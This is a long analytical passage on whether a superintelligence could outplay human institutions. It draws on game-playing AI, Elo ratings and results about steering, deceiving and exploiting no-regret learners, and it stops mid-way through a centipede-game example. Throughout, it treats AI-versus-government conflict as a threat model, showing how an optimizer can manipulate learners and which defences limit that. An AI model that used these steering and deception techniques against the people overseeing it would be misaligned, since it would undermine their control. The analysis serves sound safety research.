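Scott Aaronson, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, responds to the complexity argument that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem efficiently. They would only need to be smarter than people and have better imperfect heuristics than those evolution gave us. Gwern adds that approximate solutions are often nearly as good as exact ones, as the Swedish round trip also shows. An agent can also avoid a hard problem, as the US National Security Agency has done by breaking into computers and tapping cables to read encrypted messages instead of breaking the ciphers.

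The games support this reply. Libratus, Ataraxos and Obscuro all used approximations with no guarantee of optimal play, and they beat people whose approximations were worse.

Gwern also argues that a modest advantage in each contest can become a large one over several, and uses chess ratings to show it. Under the Elo system, a player's expected score against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400)).

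Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016. The 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.19)), or about 0.94 per game. If Komodo won each game with probability 0.94 and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8 percent of best-of-five matches.

An expected score of 0.94 counts each draw as half a win, but Gwern treats it as the share of games that Komodo would win. Komodo would also score 0.94 if it won 88 percent of games and drew the other 12 percent. Carlsen would then never win a game, and Komodo would fail to win a five-game match only if every game were drawn, about once in 40,000 matches. The rating gap is also uncertain, because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Komodo earned its mostly against other programs.

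Repetition can help or hurt the stronger player, depending on how the contests are combined. A match goes to the player who wins most of the games, so it magnifies a small advantage. But if a single defeat would get an AI system shut down, a system with a 94 percent chance of winning each contest would survive ten of them only 54 percent of the time. Human institutions can gain some protection by arranging things so that an AI system must succeed at many independent steps, with only one attempt at each.

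### Whether hard games leave more room for skill

If no one can play a game perfectly, the best human players may fall far short of perfect play, and a better player could beat them. On this view, the difficulty of finding perfect play helps the superintelligence. Checkers and Go seem to support this.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers by proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player on record, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. Even a superintelligence could have won very few games against him, because his play was already close to perfect.

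Go on a full-sized board remains unsolved, and even after centuries of expert study, the best human players turned out to be far short of the best possible play. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016. The next year its successor, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version of AlphaGo 100–0.

A hard game gives the better player an advantage only if partial progress helps, as it does in Go, where slightly better judgment about each move wins more games. If two players race to find the prime factors of a number thousands of digits long and neither can make any progress, both fail, even if one is a genius and the other a novice. Chance also narrows the gap between good and excellent players, which is one reason weaker players win more often at Stratego than at chess.

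Tests of Obscuro show how much extra thinking time helps in one hard game. Zhang and Sandholm doubled the program's time per move eight times, from 1/16 of a second to 16 seconds, and played each version against the one before. The slower version scored 56.4 percent after the first doubling and 52.3 percent after the last. Converted to Elo points and added up, the gains from this 256-fold increase in time come to about 240 points, roughly the margin by which Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player.

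These diminishing returns support the objection as it applies to raw computing power, but better methods helped more. In tests at five seconds per move, limiting the randomness of Obscuro's moves added about 150 points, while doubling the time from four to eight seconds added only about 17. A superintelligence that was just a faster version of existing programs would gain little in a game like this one, but one that invented better methods could gain much more.

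### What board games leave out

Every game in this record has fixed rules and a clear result, and is easy to practice. Sokota and colleagues limit their conclusion to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator. Straka and colleagues' simulator runs at more than 40 million frames per second. Nobody has a simulator that can replay a currency crisis or a coup with the other side making different choices. Even a perfect record of past negotiations would not show what each government would have done if its rival had made a different offer.

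Clear scores matter as much as practice. Every game Ataraxos plays ends in a clear result, but a foreign ministry may not know for decades whether a treaty served its interests. Fixed rules also stop the weaker player from changing the game. A human losing to Obscuro cannot change how the pieces move, but a legislature can rewrite the law, freeze an account or cut off a data centre's electricity. The stronger side may also be able to change the rules, by lobbying or by moving its operations to another country.

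Cicero comes closest to these conditions because it played Diplomacy with people who could talk, lie and form alliances. But even Diplomacy has a fixed board and a final score, and Cicero could learn from a large archive of earlier human games.

The objection therefore weakens any inference from these programs to politics or business. It gives less reason to think a superintelligence would lack strategic skill there, because people also act in those settings without a simulator. A diplomat may take part in a few dozen major negotiations in a career. A program that needed 163 million rehearsals would learn almost nothing from so few. Diplomats improve with experience, though, and a system that learned more from the same few negotiations would have an advantage over them.

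## How hard it is to exploit an opponent whose rule is known

Cepheus missed most of what it could have won from weaker poker programs. A superintelligence could try to collect such winnings by predicting how its opponent adapts and planning its moves accordingly. According to premise 3 of the objection, this prediction is impossible. But even if the stronger player, the *optimizer*, knows the exact rule by which the weaker player, the *learner*, chooses its moves, how much the optimizer can win depends on the rule and the game, and is sometimes very little.

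### Ten thousand rounds of matching pennies

A learner and an optimizer play 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The learner wins a round when the pennies match, and the optimizer wins when they differ. The value of the game is 0.5 per round, so the optimizer can secure an expected total of 5,000 against any opponent.

The simplest learner follows the leader: it always plays the action that would have won most often so far. It shows heads if the optimizer has shown heads more often than tails, tails if the optimizer has shown tails more often, and heads in a tie. The optimizer can work out every move in advance and show the other side, so it wins all 10,000 rounds. The optimizer ends up showing each side 5,000 times. A matcher who had shown heads every time would have won 5,000 rounds, so the learner's regret is 5,000.

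*Hedge*, also called multiplicative weights, keeps the same totals but turns them into probabilities. Each action gets the weight e^(η × total), where the total is what the action would have earned so far and η is a fixed learning rate. The learner plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. For two actions and *T* rounds, the usual learning rate is √(8 ln 2 / *T*), as Guo and Mu (2023) note in *The Optimal Strategy against Hedge Algorithm in Repeated Games*. For 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.0235. If the optimizer has shown heads one more time than tails, the learner shows heads with probability 0.506. If it has shown heads 100 more times, the probability is 0.91.

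A short calculation limits what anyone can win from this learner. Let *W* be the sum of the two weights, which starts at 2. In a round where the learner's average payoff is *m*, *W* grows by a factor of at most e^(η*m* + η²/8). (This is Hoeffding's lemma, which requires payoffs between 0 and 1.) If the learner's average payoffs add up to *M* over all *T* rounds, then at the end

*W* ≤ 2 e^(η*M* + η²*T*/8).

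*W* is also at least as large as the weight of the better action, e^(η*B*), where *B* is that action's total. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives

*B* − *M* ≤ (ln 2)/η + η*T*/8.

The left side is the learner's regret. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term on the right and enlarges the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at η = √(8 ln 2 / *T*), where it equals √(*T* ln 2 / 2), or about 59 for 10,000 rounds.

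The optimizer must show one of the two sides at least half the time, so *B* is at least 5,000. The learner therefore averages at least 4,941 and the optimizer at most 5,059. This cap holds whatever moves the optimizer makes and however much computation it uses. Luck alone typically moves the total by about 50 either way.

Alternating heads and tails wins about half of the permitted 59. In every second round, the optimizer has shown heads once more than tails, so the learner shows heads with probability 0.506 and the optimizer shows tails. Over 5,000 such rounds the gain is about 29. Guo and Mu prove that in two-player zero-sum games with two actions each and no dominant strategies, the best sequence against Hedge repeats a fixed cycle except for a short stretch at the end. In the version of matching pennies where two heads pay three pennies, their formula gives a cycle of one heads and two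 tails, the mismatcher's equilibrium proportions. The optimizer profits by ordering these moves so that the learner adjusts slightly too late.

The cap depends on the learner seeing, after each round, what both actions would have earned, and on it drawing its moves unpredictably. The optimizer already knows the probability of heads in every round. If it could also predict the draw, for instance from the seed of a random-number generator, it would win every round, as it does against a learner that follows the leader. People who randomize in their heads may not draw their moves unpredictably enough.

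With *N* actions, ln *N* replaces ln 2 in the formula, so a learner with 1,000 actions would lose at most about 186 over 10,000 rounds, only about three times the maximum for a learner with two. The number of rounds matters more. With two actions, the maximum loss per round is 0.0006 over a million rounds but 0.11 over 30, so this kind of learning protects a frequent trader far better than a government that faces a given rival a few dozen times.

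Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, study how much of the permitted gain an optimizer can collect from a broad family of learners that includes Hedge. If some of the learner's actions are bad replies to the optimizer's equilibrium strategy, the optimizer can play that strategy and profit while the learner learns to avoid them. This gain is proportional to the number of bad actions divided by the learning rate η. Alternation brings a gain proportional to η*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, even in rock-paper-scissors, where no action is a bad reply to equilibrium play. A learner that adapts quickly therefore loses less in the first way and more in the second. If it balances the two, its total loss grows like √*T*.

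In zero-sum games, a weak player can remove almost all of a perfectly informed opponent's advantage by keeping one running total per action and drawing its actions at random. This is good evidence for the objection's conclusion but not for premise 3, because the opponent can predict everything except the draw.

### Steering a learner in general-sum games

Low regret protects the learner much less in general-sum games, because the optimizer can gain without causing the learner any regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that an optimizer can earn almost its commitment value per round against any no-regret learner. The theorem assumes that the learner has no action that some mix of its other actions always matches or beats.

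The optimizer plays its commitment strategy in every round, adjusted slightly so that the reply it wants is strictly the follower's best. In the earlier game, the leader gets 2 without commitment and up to 3.5 with it. If the leader plays down 60 percent of the time, right earns the follower 0.2 more per round than left. A Hedge follower with regret below 59 therefore plays left in fewer than 300 of 10,000 rounds on average, and the leader averages at least 3.34. An AI system that cannot sign an enforceable contract could still establish a commitment through its record if it meets the same opponent often enough.

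Steering can also earn more than any commitment. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) consider a seller who offers a buyer one item per round. Each item is worth 1/4 to the buyer half the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1 a quarter of the time. The best fixed price earns the seller 1/4 per round, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

The buyer uses a *mean-based* rule, which gives almost no probability to an action whose total is well behind another's. Hedge is mean-based, and in the matching pennies example it gives a probability below 2 percent to an action that trails by 170. Formally, a rule is γ-mean-based if it gives a probability of at most γ to any action that trails by more than γ*T*, and mean-based if γ goes to zero as *T* grows. The buyer keeps separate totals for items worth 1/4, 1/2 and 1.

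Suppose the seller gives the item away for the first 5,000 rounds and then charges 1. Ignoring the learner's short delays:

- When the item is worth 1, buying never loses anything, so the buyer always buys.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 per purchase in the first half and loses 1/2 in the second. The total for buying stays positive until the end, so the buyer keeps buying.
- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 per purchase and then loses 3/4, so the total reaches zero around round 6,667 and the buyer stops.

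The seller earns 1 per round between rounds 5,000 and 6,667 and an average of 1/2 per round after that, about 3,333 in all. The buyer has almost no regret. When the item is worth 1/2, for example, the buyer earns about zero, as it would have by always buying or never buying. Buying only in the first half would have earned it much more, but regret compares its results only with those of fixed actions.

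With more bidding options and carefully timed prices, the seller can take nearly 5,000, the items' full average value to the buyer. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends this result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution. Taking nearly the full value depends on buyers bidding more than an item is worth to them. If they never do, the seller in the example can still get about 2,917 by lowering its minimum price over time.

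A buyer who keeps paying 1 for an item worth 1/2 looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or temporary. Braverman and colleagues also cite research on Bing's advertising auctions, where most bidders behaved roughly as no-regret learners would, though this doesn't show that those bidders were mean-based.

A smaller game from Deng, Schneider and Sivan illustrates the same weakness without prices. The optimizer's payoff comes first, and the 0.01 stands for any small positive number:

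| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimizer plays top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Optimizer plays bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer wants to play bottom while the learner plays right. But if it commits to bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is middle, and the optimizer loses 2. If it commits to bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average when the learner plays right. The optimizer's commitment value is therefore 0.

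The optimizer can steer a mean-based learner by playing top for the first half of the game and bottom for the second. In the first half, the learner settles on left, while middle's total payoff falls by 1 per round. After the switch, left quickly loses its small lead, and right takes over with a total of zero. Middle is the best reply to bottom, but its total takes the whole second half to recover. The learner therefore plays right nearly until the end, and in a long game the optimizer averages about 0.99 per round.

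### Learners that resist steering

The learner in the last game has low regret, but in almost every round in which it played right, it would have earned 1 more by playing middle. Such mistakes count toward a player's *swap regret*, which is how much more the player would have earned by replacing each action, every time it was played, with the best single substitute for that action. Deng, Schneider and Sivan prove that an optimizer cannot average noticeably more than its commitment value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret goes to zero. The same limit holds against any no-regret learner in a zero-sum game. It also holds against any no-regret learner that has only two actions, because low regret then implies low swap regret.

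Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2005 how to turn any no-regret learner into one with low swap regret, so this protection doesn't require much intelligence. An institution could get similar protection by checking, for each of its policies, whether another would have done better on the occasions when it used that one. Comparing the policies' overall records wouldn't reveal this.

Low swap regret is also necessary to hold an optimizer to its commitment value. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that for any learner without it, there is some game in which an optimizer earns more than that value by a fixed amount per round. The game may need 2^*N* optimizer actions for *N* learner actions.

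The protection can also be slow to take effect, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026). In one of its examples, the commitment value is 0, but the leader can average *r*/ε per round against a follower whose average swap regret is *r*, where ε is a small constant set by the game. If ε is 0.01, the leader can still average 0.5 per round against a follower whose average swap regret is only 0.005. Protecting the follower in games with private information or several turns per round requires stronger conditions than low swap regret.

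An optimizer can be weaker against several learners than against one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two no-regret learners in which the optimizer earns less than its commitment value. The remaining guarantee assumes the learners respond to the optimizer's commitment with a correlated equilibrium, which can be worse for the optimizer than the Nash equilibrium they would otherwise play.

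### The best plan is hard to find

Researchers worked out steering plans for auctions by studying that particular kind of game. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time optimizer can come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan against Hedge in every game. The theorem applies to general-sum games in which the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, though this growth can be as slow as any fixed positive power of the number of rounds. The proof encodes a traveling salesman problem in which all distances are 1 or 2. The hardness result for that problem only rules out guaranteeing a route within about 0.2% of the shortest, so the fixed amount per round is probably tiny.

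In a later preprint, *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extend the result to every mean-based learner that calculates its probabilities by a fixed rule and whose γ shrinks fast enough as play gets longer. They also let the optimizer use a mixed strategy in each round. The problem stays hard, even though mixing makes the best one-shot commitment easy to compute.

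The proof starts from the Independent Set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a network with no two joined by a line. It turns the network into a game. The optimizer has one general setup action and, for each point, an action that activates it and an action that harvests it. The learner has a neutral action that always earns zero, a "rewarding" action for each point, and an "alarm" action for each point and each line. The optimizer earns 1 when it harvests a point while the learner plays that point's rewarding action, and 0 otherwise.

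One example has three points A, B and C, with lines from A to B and from B to C, and a learner that nearly always plays the action with the highest total.

1. The optimizer plays setup for 300 rounds. This lowers the total of every rewarding action to −100 and of every alarm to −150.
2. It activates A for 150 rounds. A's rewarding action rises to 50, the highest total, and the alarms for A and for the line A–B rise to 0.
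3. It harvests A for 50 rounds and earns 1 each time. Every harvest lowers the total of A's rewarding action by 1, until it is back at 0.
4. It activates and harvests C in the same way.

The optimizer earns about 100. If it had activated B after A, the alarm for the line A–B would have risen to 150 while B's rewarding action reached only 50. The learner would have played the alarm, and the optimizer would have earned nothing from B. A good plan therefore has to use points with no lines between them.

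Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis also show how to recover such a set from any profitable plan, including one that mixes many actions in every round. They compare how often the plan has activated each point with how much setup it has done, and select a point if its count is high and the counts of all its neighbours are low. Two neighbours can both qualify only if the amount of setup has grown by at least half in between. An efficient method for finding good plans would therefore also find large independent sets.

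Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time optimizer can guarantee more than about 28 percent of what the best plan would earn in these games. The proof uses networks in which it is NP-hard to distinguish a large independent set from one 128 times smaller. The 28 percent limit follows from combining this hardness with the preprint's bounds on payoffs.

But an optimizer that misses the best plan can still gain a great deal. The theorems measure how far it falls short of an ideal planner, while its success in an actual contest depends on how it does against its opponents. Against any no-regret learner, it can use linear programming to find the best strategy to commit to, then get almost all of that strategy's value by playing it repeatedly. The two-phase plans for the auction and the three-action game require no search. The hard games are also artificial, and their size grows with the length of play.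 Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether the problem stays hard after small random changes to the payoffs.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, they find that near-optimal exploitation is easy. An optimizer that plays a best response to the learner's current probabilities in each round earns at least the value of the game, and no plan can earn more than that value plus the learner's regret. In the matching pennies example, this policy is therefore within 59 points of the best possible plan over 10,000 rounds. Exploitation thus adds little to the value of the game. In general-sum games it can gain much more, but the best plan can be intractable to compute.

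### Deceiving an opponent that follows the leader

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, treat steering as deception. Their example is a pool shark who plays badly until the opponent agrees to play for money. They define the *deception bonus* as how much more the best sequence of moves earns than the best publicly known mixed strategy, whose payoff is the commitment value. Most of their results concern follow-the-leader learners.

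Finding the best sequence against such a learner is NP-hard even in zero-sum games, and so is approximating it within any constant factor. The easy zero-sum result above is consistent with this because it is useful only against learners with low regret. Hardness can also give a learner little protection. In matching pennies, a learner that follows the leader loses every round, even though exploiting it optimally is intractable in general.

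The best plan can be very long even in a small game. Ahmadi and colleagues construct games in which the optimizer can earn nothing until it has brought nearly all of the learner's totals back to exactly zero. Each of the optimizer's actions changes the totals by a different prime number, so it takes a long sequence of actions to return them to zero together. With the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, the optimizer has five actions and the learner seven, but the shortest successful plan takes 12,901 rounds.

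When the optimizer has only a few actions, a computer can find the exact optimum by building a table with an entry for every combination of action counts. This works against Hedge and any other learner whose behaviour depends only on how many times the optimizer has used each action. With two actions per player and 10,000 rounds, the computation takes roughly a billion steps, which is easy for a laptop. With ten actions per player, it takes about 10^43 steps.

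To see how much deception typically gains, Ahmadi and colleagues generated 500 games with random payoffs for each setting. Against a learner that follows the leader, the bonus was consistently low in general-sum games and much larger in zero-sum games. The zero-sum gains depend on the learner never randomizing, since in a long game Hedge would limit them to a small amount per round. The general-sum result suggests that steering rarely adds much to commitment in games not designed for it. However, the experiments covered only small, short games, and real contests don't have random payoffs.

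### Opponents with limited memory

A learner that remembers only the last *m* rounds is easier to plan against. Ahmadi and colleagues divide the game into blocks of *m* rounds. The best plan earns at least half its payoff in either the odd-numbered or the even-numbered blocks, so the optimizer can use one set of blocks to shape the learner's memory and the other to profit from it. This secures at least half the best possible payoff if the optimizer's payoffs are never negative. For a fixed number of actions, the running time is polynomial in *m*.

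The results also cover an optimizer that knows only a list of rules the learner might be using. If both players earn zero whenever the optimizer uses a "blank" action, it can clear the learner's memory by repeating that action and then test another plan. In a long game, the optimizer still gets about half of the best possible payoff if the list and the learner's memory are short.

A *finite automaton* is a more general model of a player with limited memory. It has a fixed number of states, each specifying an action, and its next state depends on what the other player does. If the automaton is deterministic and the optimizer knows its rules, the optimizer does best in the long run by leading it around the cycle of states with the highest average payoff. A polynomial-time algorithm can find this cycle. If the automaton changes state at random, finding near-optimal play is PSPACE-complete, as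 Ahmadi and colleagues report from earlier research.

An unknown automaton can be much harder to exploit than a known one. For example, a player might cooperate only after its opponent has made one particular sequence of 40 moves, with two choices for each. This player needs only about 41 states, but finding the sequence by trial and error could take around a trillion attempts. According to Ahmadi and colleagues, Lance Fortnow and Duke Whang showed in 1994 that matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma each have a strategy that does at least as well as any other against every opponent limited to polynomial-time computation. Some games have no such strategy, because an opening move that suits one opponent can permanently provoke another.

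Elchanan Ben-Porath proved in 1993 that an automaton must be far larger than its opponent to profit from its size in a repeated two-player zero-sum game. Each player secretly draws an automaton at random from those within its size limit, with probabilities it chooses. As the limits grow, the average payoff of the player with the higher limit stays close to the value of the game unless its number of states grows exponentially with the other player's.

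In matching pennies, for example, a weaker player with 100 states can toss a coin 100 times before the game and then repeat the resulting list of moves forever. An opponent that remembered the whole list could predict every later move, but there are about 10^30 possible lists, and an automaton needs a different state to remember each one.

This protects the weaker player less than it seems to, because counting states overstates the difference in memory. A computer can distinguish 10^30 lists with 100 bits, and the weaker player needs just as many bits to store its own list. A superintelligence could easily record billions of moves, so a repeating list would protect its opponent only if the list were longer than that or the contest ended before the list repeated. Tossing a coin in every round works better, because no amount of memory helps to predict the tosses.

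## Opponents who predict each other

The optimizers in the previous section planned against opponents who did not try to predict them. Premise 3 of the objection is more plausible when each side tries to predict the other. Suppose two deterministic programs play matching pennies, and each correctly predicts the other's next move and plays the best response. The matcher's choice would then make the coins match, while the mismatcher's choice would make them differ. Both cannot happen, so at least one program must predict wrongly or fail to act on its prediction.

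Simulation doesn't help two equal players predict each other. If each program runs a copy of the other, that copy has to run a copy of the first program, and so on without end. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where a man, trying to work out which of two cups his opponent has poisoned, reasons about what the opponent thinks he will think.

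A player with much more computing power than its opponent can sometimes predict it without being predicted. Suppose the mismatcher's program always decides within a million steps and the matcher can run for ten million. The matcher can then simulate the mismatcher's whole decision and show the same side. The mismatcher cannot simulate the matcher because it would run out of steps. If it tries and shows heads when its time is up, the matcher's simulation will include that, and the matcher will show heads too. But the matcher needs a copy of the program and all its inputs, which nobody has for a cabinet or a board of directors.

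A player can also escape the regress by randomizing, since even the most capable opponent can't expect to win more than the value of the game against a fair coin toss. The regress therefore prevents equals from outguessing each other but does not protect a much weaker player who doesn't randomize.

Mutual prediction is impossible for deterministic players only in games where no combination of fixed actions is an equilibrium. Two firms choosing a technical standard, for example, can each correctly predict that the other will choose X, and each does best by choosing X.

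### Learning from play

Opponents who can't read each other's programs can still learn from each other's moves. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players, who start with probabilities for the strategies their opponents might be using, update them after every move, and play a best response to the resulting beliefs. The players repeat the same game forever, see every move, and know their own payoffs but not necessarily anyone else's. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes arbitrarily close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if each player starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategies the opponents are actually using, a condition known as a "grain of truth".

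A short calculation shows why a small weight is enough. Suppose a player gives its opponent's true strategy an initial weight of *w*. The probability that the player assigned to the moves it has seen is then at least *w* times the probability under the true strategy. If the opponent has two actions, a standard inequality implies that the squared errors in the player's predicted probabilities add up to at most

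ln(1/*w*) / 2

on average, however long the game lasts. For a weight of one in a million, this is about 6.9, so the predictions can be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 690 rounds on average.

This calculation doesn't require the opponent to learn anything, so a superintelligence could learn to predict a person who could not predict it. The opponent's strategy can be any rule for responding to past moves, including one that adapts. But the guarantee is weak for complicated opponents. If specifying the strategy takes 1,000 bits and its weight is 2^−1000, the limit rises to about 35,000 rounds. Actual learning may be much faster, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee to a player who meets its opponent a few dozen times. The player also learns only what the opponent does in situations that arise, and may remain wrong about how the opponent would respond to an untried move.

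Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better in any one round by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate. Each player expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until the player defects, and to defect from then on. Someone who expects the opponent to defect first in round 50 may do best by defecting in round 49, which is a strategy of the same kind. The players' best responses therefore stay within the set of strategies they consider possible. But the set is tiny and leaves out, for example, strategies that forgive a single defection.

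### Why broad beliefs run into trouble

A large set of strategies with this property is much harder to find, as John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005 show. In matching pennies, the matcher follows some complete deterministic rule, R, which includes how it adapts to everything it sees. The mismatcher could follow the rule "work out what R will show next and show the other side". This rule is hardly more complicated than R, so a matcher with broad beliefs should consider it possible. But a matcher following R loses to it every round. If the matcher had learned to predict this opponent, its best response would be to copy the opponent's moves, which R never does. So a matcher following R either fails to learn or doesn't best respond to what it has learned.

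Nachbar's general result, as Wyeth and colleagues summarize it, lists four properties that no set of strategies can combine in games of this kind:

- Every player learns to predict the others.
- The set includes simple variations of its members, such as the same strategy with the actions renamed.
- For every randomizing strategy, the set also includes a deterministic one that uses only actions the first plays with more than some minimum probability.
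- Every player always has a nearly best response within the set.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001. A rational player randomizes only when two actions have exactly the same expected payoff. A small random change to every payoff, say from 1 to 1.003, makes the probability of an exact tie zero, so rational players do not randomize. They then face the original contradiction, because if they learned to predict each other, at least one would have a reason to change its move. The altered game still has an equilibrium, but rational learners almost never reach it.

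### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein found a theoretical way around these results in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They give all players access to a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the oracle. A player can ask whether a program will show heads with probability greater than *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower. If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

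This last rule prevents the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether it will output heads more than half the time, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Any fixed answer would be false, because the program would never output heads if the answer were always yes and would always output heads if it were always no. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs heads exactly half the time, which is the case where the rule allows random answers.

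Players with such an oracle can consider every computable strategy as well as the best responses to their own beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, write that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's version of the problem, and they supply one. Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to their set of strategies because some of the randomizing strategies in it have no deterministic counterpart in the set. Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because payoffs can't shift by arbitrary amounts and the oracle can make two actions tie exactly.

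Players may not know what game they are in. A Bayesian player who wrongly believes that some action would be disastrous may never try it, and so never learn that the belief is wrong. To avoid this, Wyeth and colleagues have players use *Thompson sampling*. From time to time, a player randomly draws a hypothesis about its situation, with probabilities given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. For any ε > 0, the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response then approaches 1 over time.

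*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the solution "purely theoretical". A computer can approximate some reflective oracles with a series of improving guesses, but nobody can tell how accurate the current guess is. All the players must also use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this requirement hard to justify, though they suggest it might suit members of a common culture. A government and a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to use the same oracle.

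Convergence to equilibrium doesn't guarantee a good result either. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up defecting forever, since that is also an equilibrium.

### Groups that never settle

Most people and organizations do more of what has been working and less of what hasn't, rather than assigning probabilities to every possible strategy. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell called such behaviour *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments can depend on everyone's moves but not on the other players' payoffs. They proved in 2003 that no smooth uncoupled rule based on current play leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. Two games can look the same to one player but have different equilibria because the other players' payoffs differ.

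The theorem does not cover players who remember past rounds and experiment at random. Hart and Mas-Colell later showed that such players can find approximate equilibria, though the search may take a very long time. Players with low swap regret also produce a predictable long-run pattern even if they never settle, because the frequencies of their combined moves approach the set of correlated equilibria.

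Players don't necessarily converge to an equilibrium even if they know each other's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) study rules that turn the players' current mixed strategies into their next ones. Nash used one such rule to prove that equilibria exist, but following it does not always lead to an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues show that the same is true of any rule that meets a few minimal conditions.

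Some learning processes are also chaotic, so a tiny difference at the start leads to very different play later. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer studied two simple learners playing rock-paper-scissors. In the ordinary game, each learner's probabilities of choosing the three moves follow regular cycles. If a tie gives one player a small gain at the other's expense, the probabilities can change chaotically instead. Tobias Galla and Farmer found in 2013 that chaos is common in games with many actions and random payoffs when the players have mostly opposed interests and long memories.

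Chaos limits long-range prediction even for a superintelligence. If errors double every ten rounds, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 100 rounds. This supports premise 3 for the distant future of a contest. But a player usually needs to predict only the next few moves and can correct its forecast after each one.

A player can sometimes stop the chaos by playing the same mixed strategy every round, which lets its opponent learn a best response. A superintelligence that wanted a predictable opponent could therefore make itself predictable first, as the optimizer does when it repeats its commitment strategy.

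### What the players would have to tell each other

Players with unlimited computing power could still struggle to reach an equilibrium if each knew only its own payoffs. They would have to exchange information first, and *communication complexity* measures how many bits they must exchange. In a two-player game with *N* actions each, one player could send the other its payoff table, which has *N*² entries.

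Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2017 that, for some constant ε, the number of bits two players must exchange to find an ε-approximate equilibrium grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *N*. For many players with two actions each, the number of bits grows exponentially with the number of players. Mika Göös and Rubinstein showed the next year that the two-player problem needs nearly *N*² bits, so in the worst case the players can do little better than send the whole table.

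These results hold regardless of the players' computing power because they allow unlimited calculation between messages. If the messages so far fit two payoff tables that require different answers, no calculation can determine which table is the real one. The communication bounds would hold even if P = NP, unlike the lower bounds on running time from Golowich.

How long the exchange takes in practice depends on how the players communicate. With 1,000 actions each, *N*² is a million bits, which an ordinary internet connection can send in a fraction of a second. But a move chosen from 1,000 carries at most about 10 bits, so two players who communicated only through their moves would need about 50,000 rounds to exchange a million bits.

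A superintelligence could learn about a government's payoffs from budgets, speeches and stolen documents as well as from the government's moves, but the theorems assume no such prior knowledge. It might not need to find an equilibrium either, since its cautious strategy depends only on its own payoffs. But its best commitment depends on the follower's payoffs, so an institution would be harder to steer if it kept its priorities secret.

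### A theorem against superhuman AI

Mehmet Ismail, an economist at King's College London, proposed the theorem mentioned earlier, that no superhuman AI can exist if people know its strategy, play a best response to it and remain unpredictable. *Political economy of superhuman AI* (Ismail, 2022) gives the first version of the theorem, and *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* is a revision from November 2023. Ismail starts from the premise that an AI must be superhuman in general-sum games as well as zero-sum ones to count as general, according to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024).

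In the 2023 version, a superhuman machine must earn more than the human in at least one two-player game and no less in any other. The players swap roles so that neither gains from moving first. The machine must also be able to earn at least what people earn on average.

Ismail's proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or continue. With six decisions, the payoffs are:

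| Play stops at | Who decides | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | Player 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Decision 2 | Player 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Decision 3 | Player 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Decision 4 | Player 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Decision 5 | Player 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Decision 6 | Player 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Nobody stops | | 8 | 7 |

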